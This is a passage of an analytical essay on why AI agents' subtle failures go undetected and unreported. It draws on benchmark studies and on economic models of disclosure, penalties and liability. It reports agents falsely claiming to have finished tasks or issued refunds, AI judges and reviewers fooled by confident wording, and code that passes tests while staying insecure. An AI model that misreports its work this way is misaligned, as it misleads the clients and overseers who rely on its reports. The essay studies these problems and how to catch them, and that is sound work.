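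Only some false successes are subtle failures. The airline customer will probably notice when his card statement arrives without the $686. A benchmark ends when the conversation does, so it can't measure how many of these failures would still be hidden a month later. Advani's figures show that somebody who reads only the agent's last message would often mistake a failure for a success. An operator who counts closed requests for a monthly report can make the same mistake.

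### When someone else can check

In the telecom tasks, only 15 of 442 failures (3%) were false successes. The simulated customer can change the settings on a phone and see whether its connection works, so an agent that announces a repair too early will probably hear that the phone still doesn't work. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check may reduce false successes.

The evidence for this idea is thin. Advani treats it as a hypothesis because only one domain had this feature, and that domain also differs from the others in other ways. The word patterns might also be partly responsible, since several refer to refunds, orders or reservations, which come up less often when someone's phone is broken.

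One incident suggests that telecom tasks don't by themselves prevent agents from falsely claiming success. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) describe a run of a telecom task without a simulated customer. The agent declared the task done after its connection test showed 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

A second party can only check what it can see. For example, a shopper can see whether her refund arrived, which should discourage an agent from falsely claiming to have issued one, but she can't tell whether the amount followed the shop's policy.

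### What AI judges and simple classifiers caught

Few operators want to read 10,000 conversations a month, so a common solution is to have a second language model, called an AI judge, read each one and decide whether the agent succeeded. Zendesk checks its resolutions in roughly this way.

Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani scored them by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

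The highest score any judge achieved was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's last message. Telling the judges to go through a checklist didn't raise the maximum, and neither did giving them the full task specification, which is more than the agent had. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's tone, because they consistently rated honest failures, such as an agent apologising, as more suspicious than false successes, such as an agent confidently announcing a refund it hadn't made.

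Advani got better results from much simpler classifiers, which count the words and word pairs in a trajectory and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. This result may be partly circular, because word patterns also produced the labels, but a classifier that was not given the last message did almost as well as one given only that message.

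For AppWorld, Advani reports an AUROC of at most 0.54 for the judges and 0.95 for the best classifier, but these numbers are weak evidence of how well either can detect false claims of success. All 200 runs given to the judges were failures, and in half of them the agent had admitted it. The judges assessed whether the agent completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer no every time and give both groups the same score, which makes the AUROC 0.5. A score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that a judge missed anything. The classifier's 0.95 means that it can identify which failed agents will claim success, but the agents' own database entries already record that. Operators need to tell false claims from true ones, and only the tau2-bench figures measure this.

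Advani also reports that if staff review the 10% of tau2-bench trajectories ranked most suspicious, they find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. These figures exaggerate the classifier's advantage. The accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the trajectories the classifier was tested on, but about 45% of those the judge was tested on. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging one trajectory in ten. The classifier is still better by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

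At that rate, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so a person still has to check them. The method also transfers poorly between domains. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. A simple classifier got back to around 0.8 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, but someone first has to determine the correct labels for those examples.

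### Violations inside successful tasks

An agent can also reach the right result while breaking the rules. For example, it might refund the correct $60 for the lamp without checking that the person asking had bought it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. Advani's method would not find it because the method covers only tasks that failed.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, checking, for example, whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly and did what it said it had done. The share of successes with at least one violation ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 79% by the benchmark's own standard and 58% when successes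 with violations were excluded.

These percentages are a poor measure of harm, because an unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden refund. But they show how much a check of the final result can miss.

The judge also did surprisingly well. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline cases of corrupt success by hand and found that it was right in about 94 to 95% of them. It may have helped that the judge had the policy, the correct solution and a list of specific things to look for. But they checked only cases the judge had flagged, so the result doesn't show how many violations it missed. Advani's judges also had the task specification in one condition and still did poorly. It seems that a judge with the policy can flag violations with few false alarms, but nobody has shown that it finds most violations, and a judge that reads only the conversation is in a worse position.

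Similarly, an agent can write code that works but isn't safe. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems and got 1,030 usable results. They checked code that passed the ordinary tests with a security scanner and a risk score, then reviewed the 252 suspicious cases by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of all results. In one, the agent had to repair a program that let attackers run their own commands. It renamed some variables and added a check on the length of the input, but left the dangerous command in place. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless input.

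The 170 cases exclude any weakness that both the scanner and the risk score missed. On the other hand, every task concerned security and every system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so 16.5% is not a rate for programming agents in general. Some of the systems had an AI reviewer, which rarely flagged the problem. That is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it sounds, because the sample contains only problems that made it into the final code and leaves out any that a reviewer caught earlier.

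### Better models

These problems may go away as models improve, and some evidence supports this. GPT-5.2 had by far the lowest share of false successes in Advani's data, and the results of Wang and colleagues include some of the newest models.

One experiment had agents in telecom tasks end each message with a label for the stage they had reached, such as "ready to act" or "completed", and compared the label with the actual state of the task. Labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct about 88% of the time once the task was done, but only 6 to 12% of the time in the middle of it. Labels from three models from the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were correct 74 to 100% of the time in the middle and only 48 to 64% at the end. (The figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error that would otherwise have reduced its score to zero.) All the wrong labels these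 three models gave at the end said that the task was still unfinished, which is annoying for the client but is the opposite of a false success.

The newest models seem more careful about claiming completion, at least in telecom tasks, where false success was already rare. But an agent can correctly report that it finished a task and still have done the task wrong. A refund agent that pays $80 and labels the lamp request "completed" has reported its progress accurately, even if $80 was the wrong amount.

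Whether an agent accurately reports unfinished work may also depend on the circumstances. In separate scripted tests, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of reports that wrongly claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Real agents often hand work to other systems.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience at Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, these models often claimed to have finished when they hadn't. AI reviewers sometimes accepted these claims, occasionally even when they were instructed to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Yet when simply asked whether they had followed all their instructions, the agents typically answered honestly that they hadn't. The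 researcher gives a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but thinks it will very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to check.

This is one person's impression, and newer models have come out since, but the suspected cause is more general. If developers train models on tasks where the grader can't easily tell good work from bad, they reward work that looks good. Training will then be slower to remove the failures that graders miss than the ones they notice.

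Suppose a better model cuts the refund agent's visible failures from 300 to 30 a month and its subtle ones from 200 to 100. That helps everyone, but subtle failures rise from 40% to 77% of the total, and a shop that hears of only 30 or so problems a month has less reason to look for the rest.

### Better monitors

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, and automated monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Monitors for the generative-AI services also had a higher false-alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services.

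The study covers problems such as slow responses and failed deployments, not mistakes by agents. It also can't include incidents that nobody noticed. Many of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other services, so the gap may well have narrowed since. But one finding also applies to agents. Users often found and reported invalid output, where the system runs without an error but gives a bad answer. A monitor that checks for slow or failed responses can't detect a problem in that case, or in the case of the lamp.

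A monitor that compared payments with the refund policy would catch the excessive refund for the lamp. For other tasks, checking the agent's work may take as much effort as doing it, as when someone has to judge whether an agent's legal research missed an important case.

A better monitor raises *q* if the shop installs it. If only the operator installs one, *q* stays the same unless the operator tells the shop what it finds.

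### Are subtle failures mostly harmless?

Failures that nobody notices often do little damage. Many corrupt successes are probably trivial, and most shops could absorb an extra $20 for a lamp.

A serious failure can be hard to detect, because people can fail to notice a danger until something sets it off. Bai and colleagues rated 75 of their 170 silent failures as high or critical in severity and only one as low. They chose tasks about security, so serious problems were likely, and nobody attacked the code to see what would happen. Still, every one of these results had passed its tests. The average risk score was higher when the agent had added a protection that attackers could get around than when it had left the protection out.

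Even small failures can add up to a large loss if they go undetected. Suppose one flaw keeps causing the same failure, outsiders detect each instance with probability *q*, and the operator fixes the flaw as soon as outsiders detect one. The failure then happens 1/*q* times on average before the fix. If each failure causes a $20 loss, the average total is about $22 when *q* = 0.9 (1.1 failures) and $400 when *q* = 0.05 (20 failures). A subtle failure could therefore be 18 times smaller than a visible one and still do as much damage before anyone outside the operator notices.

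## Whether to report a failure the operator knows about

Operators sometimes learn of failures that nobody outside has noticed. Suppose an engineer at the software company sees the $80 refund for the lamp in the logs and realises that the current policy allows only $60. The company can tell the shop or keep quiet. According to premise 3, the company loses more by telling the shop than by keeping quiet when discovery is unlikely.

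### The reporting rule

A report costs the company *R* for certain, while silence costs it *q* × *S* on average, the discovery probability times the discovery penalty. A company that cares only about money, and doesn't mind risk, therefore reports when

*q* × *S* > *R*.

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, used the same reasoning to explain crime. He assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of any other use of their time and resources. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to the person, weighted by how likely each one is.) If the offence brings in *Y*, the probability of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is as bad as losing *f* dollars, the expected utility is

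*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone who values every dollar equally, this is *Y* − *p* × *f*. The same calculation applies to hiding a failure, even where hiding it is legal. The operator saves the $10 that a report would have cost and loses *S* with probability *q*.

In the refund example, *S* is $40, so the operator reports any failure whose probability of discovery is above 10/40, or 0.25. It reports the visible failures, which have a 0.9 probability of discovery, but not the subtle ones, which have a probability of 0.05. Silence about a subtle failure costs the operator only $2 on average, and saves it $1,600 a month in total. The rule doesn't include the shop's loss. If the agent overpaid by $2,000 instead of $20, the operator would still keep quiet unless the larger sum made discovery more likely or the penalty bigger, which it probably would.

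Repair accounts for $4 of the $10, and an operator may do it without telling anyone. If one outdated policy document causes 200 subtle failures every month, the repair costs 200 × $4 = $800, removes an expected penalty of $400 a month, and pays for itself in two months. Telling the shop about the past failures would cost another $6 per failure and save only $2. A selfish operator might therefore correct the document and keep quiet. The shop would stop losing money, but it would never learn that it had been overpaying by $4,000 a month.

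### One flaw behind many failures

The result can change if the shop investigates what it finds. Outsiders discover about 10 of the 200 subtle failures each month. Suppose each discovery has a 3% chance of prompting a search that turns up all the others. The chance of such a search in any month is then about 26%. Including failures found through these searches raises the average probability that outsiders find a particular failure from 0.05 to about 0.30. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the operator is better off reporting.

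This is a serious limit on premise 3, because 3% isn't much. An accountant who finds two identical overpayments might well look for a third. The premise is most likely to hold for failures with no common cause, such as misjudging whether one blurry photo shows a broken lamp. It also holds for clients who correct each error without looking for others.

### How large the penalty would have to be

If *q* is low, a client or regulator could try to compensate with a larger penalty. This is tempting because, as Becker explained, catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, whereas a bigger fine costs society almost nothing, since the money goes from one person to another. If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them enormously.

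The operator would report a subtle failure only if the penalty *S* exceeded *R*/*q* = $10/0.05 = $200, which is 200 times the fee and ten times what the shop lost on the lamp. If *q* were 0.01, *S* would have to exceed $1,000.

Contracts rarely allow this. Software vendors often limit their liability to the fees for some period, and courts in the United States and England can refuse to enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects. An operator also can't pay more than it has. If all 200 failures from one month were discovered together, the operator would owe $40,000, or four months' income. If it had only $15,000, it could pay at most $75 for each failure, even though the contract set the penalty at $200.

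Large penalties can also seem unfair. Of 200 identical failures, the operator would pay $200 for each of about 10 and nothing for the rest. Becker accepted that society might count such unequal treatment as a loss in itself, and that judges or juries might be unwilling to convict if the punishment were very severe. He noted that England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had the death penalty for less serious crimes but rarely used it. A shop manager may similarly hesitate to demand $200 from a useful supplier over a $20 mistake. If the operator expects her to hesitate, the penalty in the contract won't deter it much.

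Operators that never knew about the failure would also pay the penalty, unless the shop could prove which ones knew. The penalty would also give a dishonest operator more reason to destroy evidence. With *S* at $200, an operator that lowers *q* from 0.05 to 0.01 by deleting its logs brings the expected cost of silence back down to $2.

Raising *q* to 0.25 and leaving *S* at $40 would have the same effect on the operator's decision as raising *S* to $200, because the expected penalty is $10 either way. Raising *q* would avoid most of these problems, but someone would have to pay for the extra checking.

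### A lower price for those who report

A client could instead lower the penalty for failures that the operator reports. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added this option to Becker's model. An authority examines people with probability *p* and makes those who have committed a harmful act pay *s*. Anyone who confesses beforehand pays *r* and is not examined.

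An offender confesses if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. Since people can choose whichever is smaller, they commit the act only if it benefits them by at least that much. If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, or slightly lower, every offender confesses, but the number of offences hardly changes. The authority saves the cost of examining those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell show that the argument also applies to accidents, which are closer to an AI agent's mistakes. For example, a firm may take precautions against a chemical spill and report any spill that still happens.

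For a subtle failure, *q* × *S* is $2. If the shop can reduce the operator's cost of reporting one to slightly less than $2, a purely selfish operator will report all 200. But the operator still loses only about $2 per failure, so it has no more reason to prevent them than before. It wouldn't spend $3 to avoid a mistake that costs the shop $20.

Getting operators to report failures may still be worth the expense. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that an early report of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and for subtle failures this is probably the main benefit. The savings on enforcement, which they emphasise, are small when few failures would have been checked anyway. In their formula, confession saves *p* × *c* in examination costs but adds (1 − *p*) × *d* in administration, where *c* is the cost of one examination and *d* is the cost of collecting one payment. If the shop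 spends $3 to check a refund and $0.50 to process a report, and it checks 5% of refunds, confession saves 15 cents in examination costs and adds about 48 cents in administration.

Reducing the cost of a report from $10 to $2 is also hard, because only part of it is a penalty the shop can waive. Suppose the shop lets the operator keep the $1 fee and pays the $4 for the repair. The operator still expects to lose $5 in business, so the shop would have to pay the operator at least $3 more. The shop would then spend at least $8 on each report, or $1,600 a month, to learn about $4,000 in overpayments. This is worthwhile only if it can recover the money or have the flaw fixed.

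A flat payment of $8 would also encourage false confessions. An operator that reported a correct refund as a mistake would lose the $1 fee and $5 in expected business, but it would have nothing to repair and would gain $2 overall. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, nobody confesses to something they didn't do, because confessing never earns money. The shop would have to check each report, but that is much easier than searching 10,000 refunds, because the operator has said which refund to check.

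A single price doesn't suit every failure. Kaplow and Shavell list three reasons why people stay silent in practice:

- the discount for confessing may be too small
- people may underestimate the penalty or not realise that they did anything wrong
- some people know that nobody is likely to catch them

The last reason matters most for subtle failures. If *q* is only 0.01 for a failure, staying silent costs the operator an expected 40 cents, so the operator won't pay $2 to report it, and the failures that are hardest to detect go unreported. For visible failures, a $2 price would be too low. The operator now pays $10 for each one, and paying only $2 would give it less reason to avoid them.

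Kaplow and Shavell suggest a large discount on the punishment for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one when they have a lot. The shop could similarly refuse any discount after a shopper has complained.

### What it costs to reward early bad news

Half of the $10 in the example comes from what the client may do after hearing the news. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies this problem within firms. A worker decides how hard to work on a project and then privately learns how likely it is to succeed. His manager can't observe his effort and would like to hear early if the prospects are bad.

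If the manager uses the worker's warning only to prepare for failure, for example by licensing another firm's technology as a backup, she doesn't have to pay him extra to be honest. The project still runs to its end, and she can base his pay on the result. But if she cancels the project, nobody finds out how it would have gone, and she loses her evidence about how hard he worked.

An example with distributions like those in one of Levitt and Snyder's illustrations shows the cost. Suppose that without effort, the probability of success is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Effort costs the worker $1 and raises the average probability from 1/2 to 2/3. (The chance that the probability is below *x* falls from *x* to *x*².) If the manager never cancels, a $6 bonus for success is just enough to make effort worthwhile, because effort raises the chance of earning the bonus by 1/6, which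 is worth $1. The average bonus payment is then $4.

Suppose she cancels every project with less than a 50% chance of success. She has to pay the worker for warning her that a project is in trouble, or he will keep quiet and hope it succeeds. But a lazy worker can collect this payment too. To make effort worthwhile again, she has to pay $12 for success and $6 for a warning, which raises her average payment to $8.50. If she cancels only projects with less than a 20% chance, she pays about $4.50 on average.

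Levitt and Snyder conclude that the manager should commit in advance to letting some bad projects continue, even though they will probably lose money. If she can't commit credibly, she may do better not to ask for warnings at all. If the shop cancels the contract, it never learns how well the operator would have done. Correcting an overpayment doesn't have this problem. The shop could promise not to terminate the contract over failures the operator reports itself, but promising to renew it would be harder.

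The manager in this model also has an advantage over the shop, because she eventually sees whether the project failed if she lets it continue. When a failure is subtle, the shop usually mistakes it for a success and pays the operator for one. If success earns $12, a discovered failure earns nothing, and *q* is 0.05, an operator who stays silent about a failure earns 0.95 × $12 = $11.40 on average. The shop would have to pay at least that much for an admission, so the operator would earn at most 60 cents more for good work than for an admitted failure, and would have little reason to make an effort.

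Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test their model. They supported it with familiar examples, such as lighter sentences for people who plead guilty and honour codes that treat those who come forward more leniently.

### What a client can infer from silence

The calculation so far assumes that the shop learns nothing from silence. Grossman (1981) challenged this assumption in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He considered a seller who has no competitors and will never meet the same buyers again. Such a seller has every reason to hide bad news, but rational buyers can still work out the truth from his silence.

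Suppose a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave the label blank or write "at least six apples". Buyers should take that label to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should take a blank label to mean that the box is empty. The seller expects this, so he states the true number. Economists call this "unraveling", because each seller with better news than the rest of the silent group has a reason to leave it, until only those with the worst news are left. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* in 1981.

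If this happened with AI agents, premise 3 would be doubtful. A shop that heard nothing about subtle failures would assume there were many and look for another supplier. The operator would probably lose more business by staying silent than by admitting to 200 mistakes.

Real buyers are less suspicious than those in Grossman's model. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a study in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, tested the idea in the laboratory with a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average, so the senders apparently had some reason to think that receivers would not assume the worst when information was missing.

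Investors in listed companies may be harder to fool. According to UCLA Anderson Review, when management is silent, they try to infer what it is withholding, and they can compare its silence with outside news such as analysts' notes. A shop that pays $10,000 a month for refund handling probably has nobody assigned to consider what the supplier left out.

### When the seller may not know

Even perfectly rational buyers may not assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) covers the case where the seller may have no information to disclose. A seller with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one who doesn't know.

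Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely and buyers think there is a 75% chance that the seller has counted them. He then reveals any number above about 33 and hides anything lower. Out of 100 boxes, 25 have blank labels because nobody counted the apples, and these contain 50 apples on average. Another 25 have blank labels because the seller counted and hid the number, and these contain about 17 on average. Boxes with blank labels therefore contain about 33 apples on average, so a seller with 20 gains by leaving the label blank. If buyers were 99% sure that he had counted, he could hide only numbers below about 9, and unraveling would be complete only if they were certain.

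Subtle failures fit Dye's case well. The operator may not have compared any refunds with the policy, and the shop usually can't tell whether the operator has. If half of 100 operators have a serious subtle flaw and 90 have checked for it, 45 find nothing wrong and can publish the results. The 45 that find the flaw stay silent, as do the 10 that never checked. Of these 55 silent operators, 50 have the flaw, so a client should be very suspicious of silence. But if only 10 have checked, 5 publish good results and 95 are silent. About 53% of the silent operators then have the flaw, hardly more than the 50% among all operators, and it is almost impossible to pick out the 5 that know about it.

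An operator can't deny knowing about visible failures as easily as hidden ones. People expect shoppers to complain, so an operator that claims to have heard of no problems would look dishonest or incompetent.

An operator with a good record also has trouble proving it, because someone has to check the agent's work to confirm that it made no subtle mistakes. Grossman discusses warranties for cases where quality is hard to verify but breakdowns are easy to see. A warranty doesn't help much when failures are hard to see. If an operator promises to repay every $20 overpayment that the shop discovers, and the shop discovers 5% of them, a careless operator with 200 subtle failures a month would pay about $200. A careful one with 20 would pay about $20. Even the careless operator can afford the promise, so a buyer learns little from it about how many subtle failures either one has.

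A legal duty to disclose can change what silence means. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model companies that risk lawsuits if they withhold bad news. This threat leads the companies to disclose less good news, and their silence becomes more reassuring. Marinovic and Varas conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get companies to share information. But the threat is weaker for subtle failures because they are less likely to be discovered. Even if a contract requires disclosure, silence should give a shop little reassurance when the expected penalty for it is only $2.

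### Operators that want to be honest

Many people would report the overpaid lamp because it is the right thing to do. Becker's model has room for this. The number of offences a person commits depends partly on willingness to break the law, and he notes that education might make people more law-abiding. Let *h* be the amount of money an operator would give up to avoid hiding one failure. The rule then becomes

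*q* × *S* + *h* > *R*.

For a subtle failure, *h* has to be more than $8. Many managers would readily pay that for one lamp, but for 200 failures a month it comes to $1,600, or 16% of the operator's income. Some firms would still report every failure, though they would then have higher costs than competitors that don't.

A firm can fail to report a failure even when each employee usually passes on bad news. Suppose the engineer has to tell her manager, the manager has to tell the head of the company, and the head has to tell the shop. If each of them passes on bad news 80% of the time, the shop learns of only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the failures the engineer finds. The engineer may also be unsure whether the $80 was a mistake, since the shop might have made an exception. Even someone who would never hide a clear mistake finds it easier to stay silent about a doubtful one.

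Professional duty can make reporting more likely by giving an individual something to lose by staying silent. An auditor or a licensed engineer who conceals a serious problem may lose the right to practise, which can matter more to them than anything the client could charge the firm. People who run AI agents usually don't need a licence. Independence can also help, but it has limits. Levitt and Snyder observe that outside auditors can report bad news freely because they didn't cause it, but an auditor who later realises that he missed a fraud has a reason to hide his own mistake.

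People who want to be honest can also find respectable reasons to say nothing. The operator might worry that if it revealed which refunds the agent gets wrong, shoppers would start claiming for broken lamps. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine this argument and appeals to trade secrets for AI systems that make decisions, including agents. They accept that such concerns are sometimes valid, but argue that firms shouldn't have the final say on what to disclose because these concerns can also hide self-serving behaviour. They add that a firm can disclose different things to different audiences. The operator could tell the shop about the errors with lamp refunds without telling shoppers.

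Cofone and Strandburg propose that error rates, and differences in those rates between groups, should trigger further disclosure. A regulator might, for example, ask questions if the refund agent made far more mistakes against shoppers than in their favour. This would help with failures that someone has counted, but the operator may be the only one who could count the subtle ones.

Employees can also make concealment riskier. Suppose five people at the company know about a failure and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. This raises *q* from 0.05 to about 0.14 and the expected cost of silence from $2 to about $5.65. That is still less than $10, so a purely selfish company would keep quiet, but it would be $3.65 better off if nobody there had found the failure.

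## Whether to look for failures, and what the law requires

The operator decides how hard to look for failures (premise 4), so an operator that would rather not find any can choose not to look. Unlike an operator that knowingly conceals a failure from the client, one that never looked can answer every question truthfully, and its engineers have nothing to leak.

Operators often have an innocent explanation for not looking for failures. Suppose an engineer suggests a program that compares each refund with the shop's policy every night. If her manager refuses because he would have to tell the shop what it found, he has chosen not to know. But he might refuse because the team is busy, or nobody might think of the program at all. The shop gets the same report in every case. Only a record of the manager's reasons would distinguish these cases, and he is unlikely to write down that he wanted to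 avoid telling the shop.

### What a search is worth to the operator

Suppose the shop's contract requires the operator to report every failure it finds, and the operator complies. The operator can still choose what to look for. It pays the $10 reporting cost for each failure it finds, and the $40 penalty for each failure it misses that an outsider finds.

| | Visible failures | Subtle failures |
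|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 3% | 2% |
| Expected penalty if the operator doesn't find one | $36 | $2 |
| Cost of finding and reporting one, apart from the search | $10 | $10 |
| Gain from finding one | $26 | −$8 |
| Gain per task handled | $0.78 | −$0.16 |

The operator would pay up to 78 cents a task for a search that finds every visible failure. It wouldn't search for subtle failures even if the search were free, because finding them would lose it 16 cents a task. Over 10,000 tasks, an honest operator saves $1,600 by leaving the engineer's program switched off, the same amount that a dishonest operator saves by hiding subtle failures.

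A search that finds both visible and subtle failures is still worth 62 cents a task, so an operator that can't search for visible failures alone will accept finding the subtle ones too. But a search for visible failures alone is easy to set up. For example, a program that looks for angry messages finds many visible failures but none of the lamp overpayments.

Looking for subtle failures can also save an operator money if one flaw causes all of them. Reporting and repairing a month's 200 failures costs $2,000 and then saves $400 a month in expected penalties, so if the search is free, the operator recovers its money in five months. An operator that expects to keep the client for years should therefore look. The case for not looking is stronger near the end of a contract, or when each failure has its own cause.

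The result also depends on whether the operator must report what it finds. An operator that is allowed to keep its findings private loses nothing by looking, and might fix any failures it finds without disclosing them.

### Liability as a reason to find out

The law could give an operator a reason to look for failures by making it pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, shows that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless, the firm acquires as much information about the risks it creates as society would want. Because the firm bears the whole loss, it gets the full benefit of knowing more.

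For example, imagine a one-in-four chance that the refund agent is using an outdated policy, which would cost the shop $4,000. Updating the policy and redoing the affected refunds costs $800, and finding out whether this is necessary costs $200. An operator that pays for all harm has three choices:

- do nothing, at an average cost of $1,000
- update everything without checking, for $800
- find out first and update only if necessary, at an average cost of $200 + ¼ × $800 = $400

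The operator first finds out whether the policy is outdated, which is also the cheapest choice for the operator and the shop together. But if outsiders trace the loss to the operator only 5% of the time, doing nothing costs it $50 on average. Even if it knew the policy was outdated, it wouldn't spend $800 to avoid an expected bill of $200, so the information is worthless to it.

Multiplying the damages by 20 would restore the incentive, but the operator would then owe $80,000 when caught. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) studies what a regulator can do when liability is capped. In its model, a firm decides how much evidence to gather before launching a product, and the regulator can penalise it only if the product causes damage. The regulator may do better by offering a choice of contracts than by setting a single penalty. Under any workable scheme of this type, firms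 that initially think their product is more dangerous gather more evidence. This is encouraging where operators have limited assets, but a penalty triggered by damage works only if somebody notices the damage.

Strict liability also differs from rules that depend on what the firm knew. Some of these rules require at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant consciously ignored a risk. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that the creators of AI models might try to escape such liability by not examining their models' output. This is a prediction, not a finding about how firms behave, but the arithmetic supports it. If the shop could penalise only failures that the operator knew about, the operator would lose $10 by finding even a visible failure and save nothing. Courts can avoid this by treating the failure to look as carelessness, but they then have to decide how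 much looking was reasonable.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A contract that requires the operator to report the failures it finds also gives it a reason not to look for them. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found the same effect for sellers who can test their products. In their model, sellers test and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary, but may not test when it is mandatory.

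Suppose 100 operators each run an agent, and 50 of the agents have a serious flaw. A client will pay $10,000 a month for a sound agent and $6,000 for a flawed one. No operator knows which kind it has, and a test costs $500. If disclosure is voluntary and clients assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, an operator that doesn't test gets $6,000. One that tests has an even chance of getting $10,000 or $6,000, which averages $7,500 after the cost of the test, so every operator tests.

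Now suppose the law requires operators to publish any results they have. Clients can infer that a silent operator never tested, so they pay it the average value of $8,000. Testing still brings in $7,500, so nobody tests, and clients know less than they would without the law.

The experiments on silence suggest that clients in real markets are probably less suspicious than this. If they pay $8,000 to any silent operator, an operator with no duty to disclose earns $8,500 on average by testing and publishing only good results. It therefore tests, but hides the result half the time. A duty to disclose would still end the testing, though clients would lose less, because they were seeing only the good results.

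The paradox disappears if the law requires testing as well as disclosure. It also depends on operators obeying the law, because clients have reason to be suspicious again if an operator can test in secret and say nothing. The paradox is much weaker if operators can repair what they find. If fixing the flaw costs $800 and clients believe it has been fixed, testing brings in an average of $9,100, and operators test even when they have to disclose. Many faults in AI agents are repairable, so a duty to disclose may discourage testing less than it does in the simple model. Operators will be most reluctant to look for faults that they don't know how to fix.

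### When a search makes punishment more likely

Looking for failures also creates evidence. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed strict liability, under which a company is liable for its employees' wrongdoing even if nobody in charge was at fault. A company that polices its staff can prevent some offences, but it also makes the remaining ones easier for the government to discover, so strict liability can punish it for policing itself. A firm that runs an AI agent is in a similar position, although the agent isn't an employee.

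Suppose the operator searches for subtle failures and cuts them from 200 to 100 a month. Its search leaves records that a court could demand or an employee could leak, so the chance that an outsider discovers each remaining failure rises from 0.05 to 0.15. If the penalty is $40 per discovered failure, the expected monthly penalties rise from 200 × 0.05 × $40 = $400 to 100 × 0.15 × $40 = $600. The operator can therefore expect to pay $200 more a month, plus the cost of the search, even though it has halved the harm.

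This happens only if the search exposes more than it prevents. If the operator had cut the failures to 50, its expected penalties would have fallen to $300. The law can also change the result. Arlen and Kraakman compare strict liability with schemes that reduce a company's penalty if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing, and favour a mixture of the two. In the example, if the penalty were reduced from $40 to $25 for operators that search, their expected total would fall to $375, slightly less than they would pay if they didn't search. Some American states have gone further and made environmental audit reports privileged, which restricts their use as evidence. A similar privilege for AI agents would encourage operators to look, but it could also keep the findings from the people who lost money.

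Reducing penalties for companies that police themselves well works only if the authorities can tell which companies do. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about how well internal compliance systems work, so companies adopt cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. In the paper's reading, existing studies suggest that many companies have done so. An operator of AI agents could do the same by installing an impressive-looking monitor that detects only slow replies and angry customers.

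Insurers face the same temptation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that insurers and policyholders trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. It recommends making it easy to report incidents anonymously to a shared database, and warns against giving firms blanket immunity in return for certification. Anonymous reports would help other operators learn about the outdated policy, but the shop wouldn't learn from them which operator had overpaid its customers.

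### Whether checking is becoming too expensive

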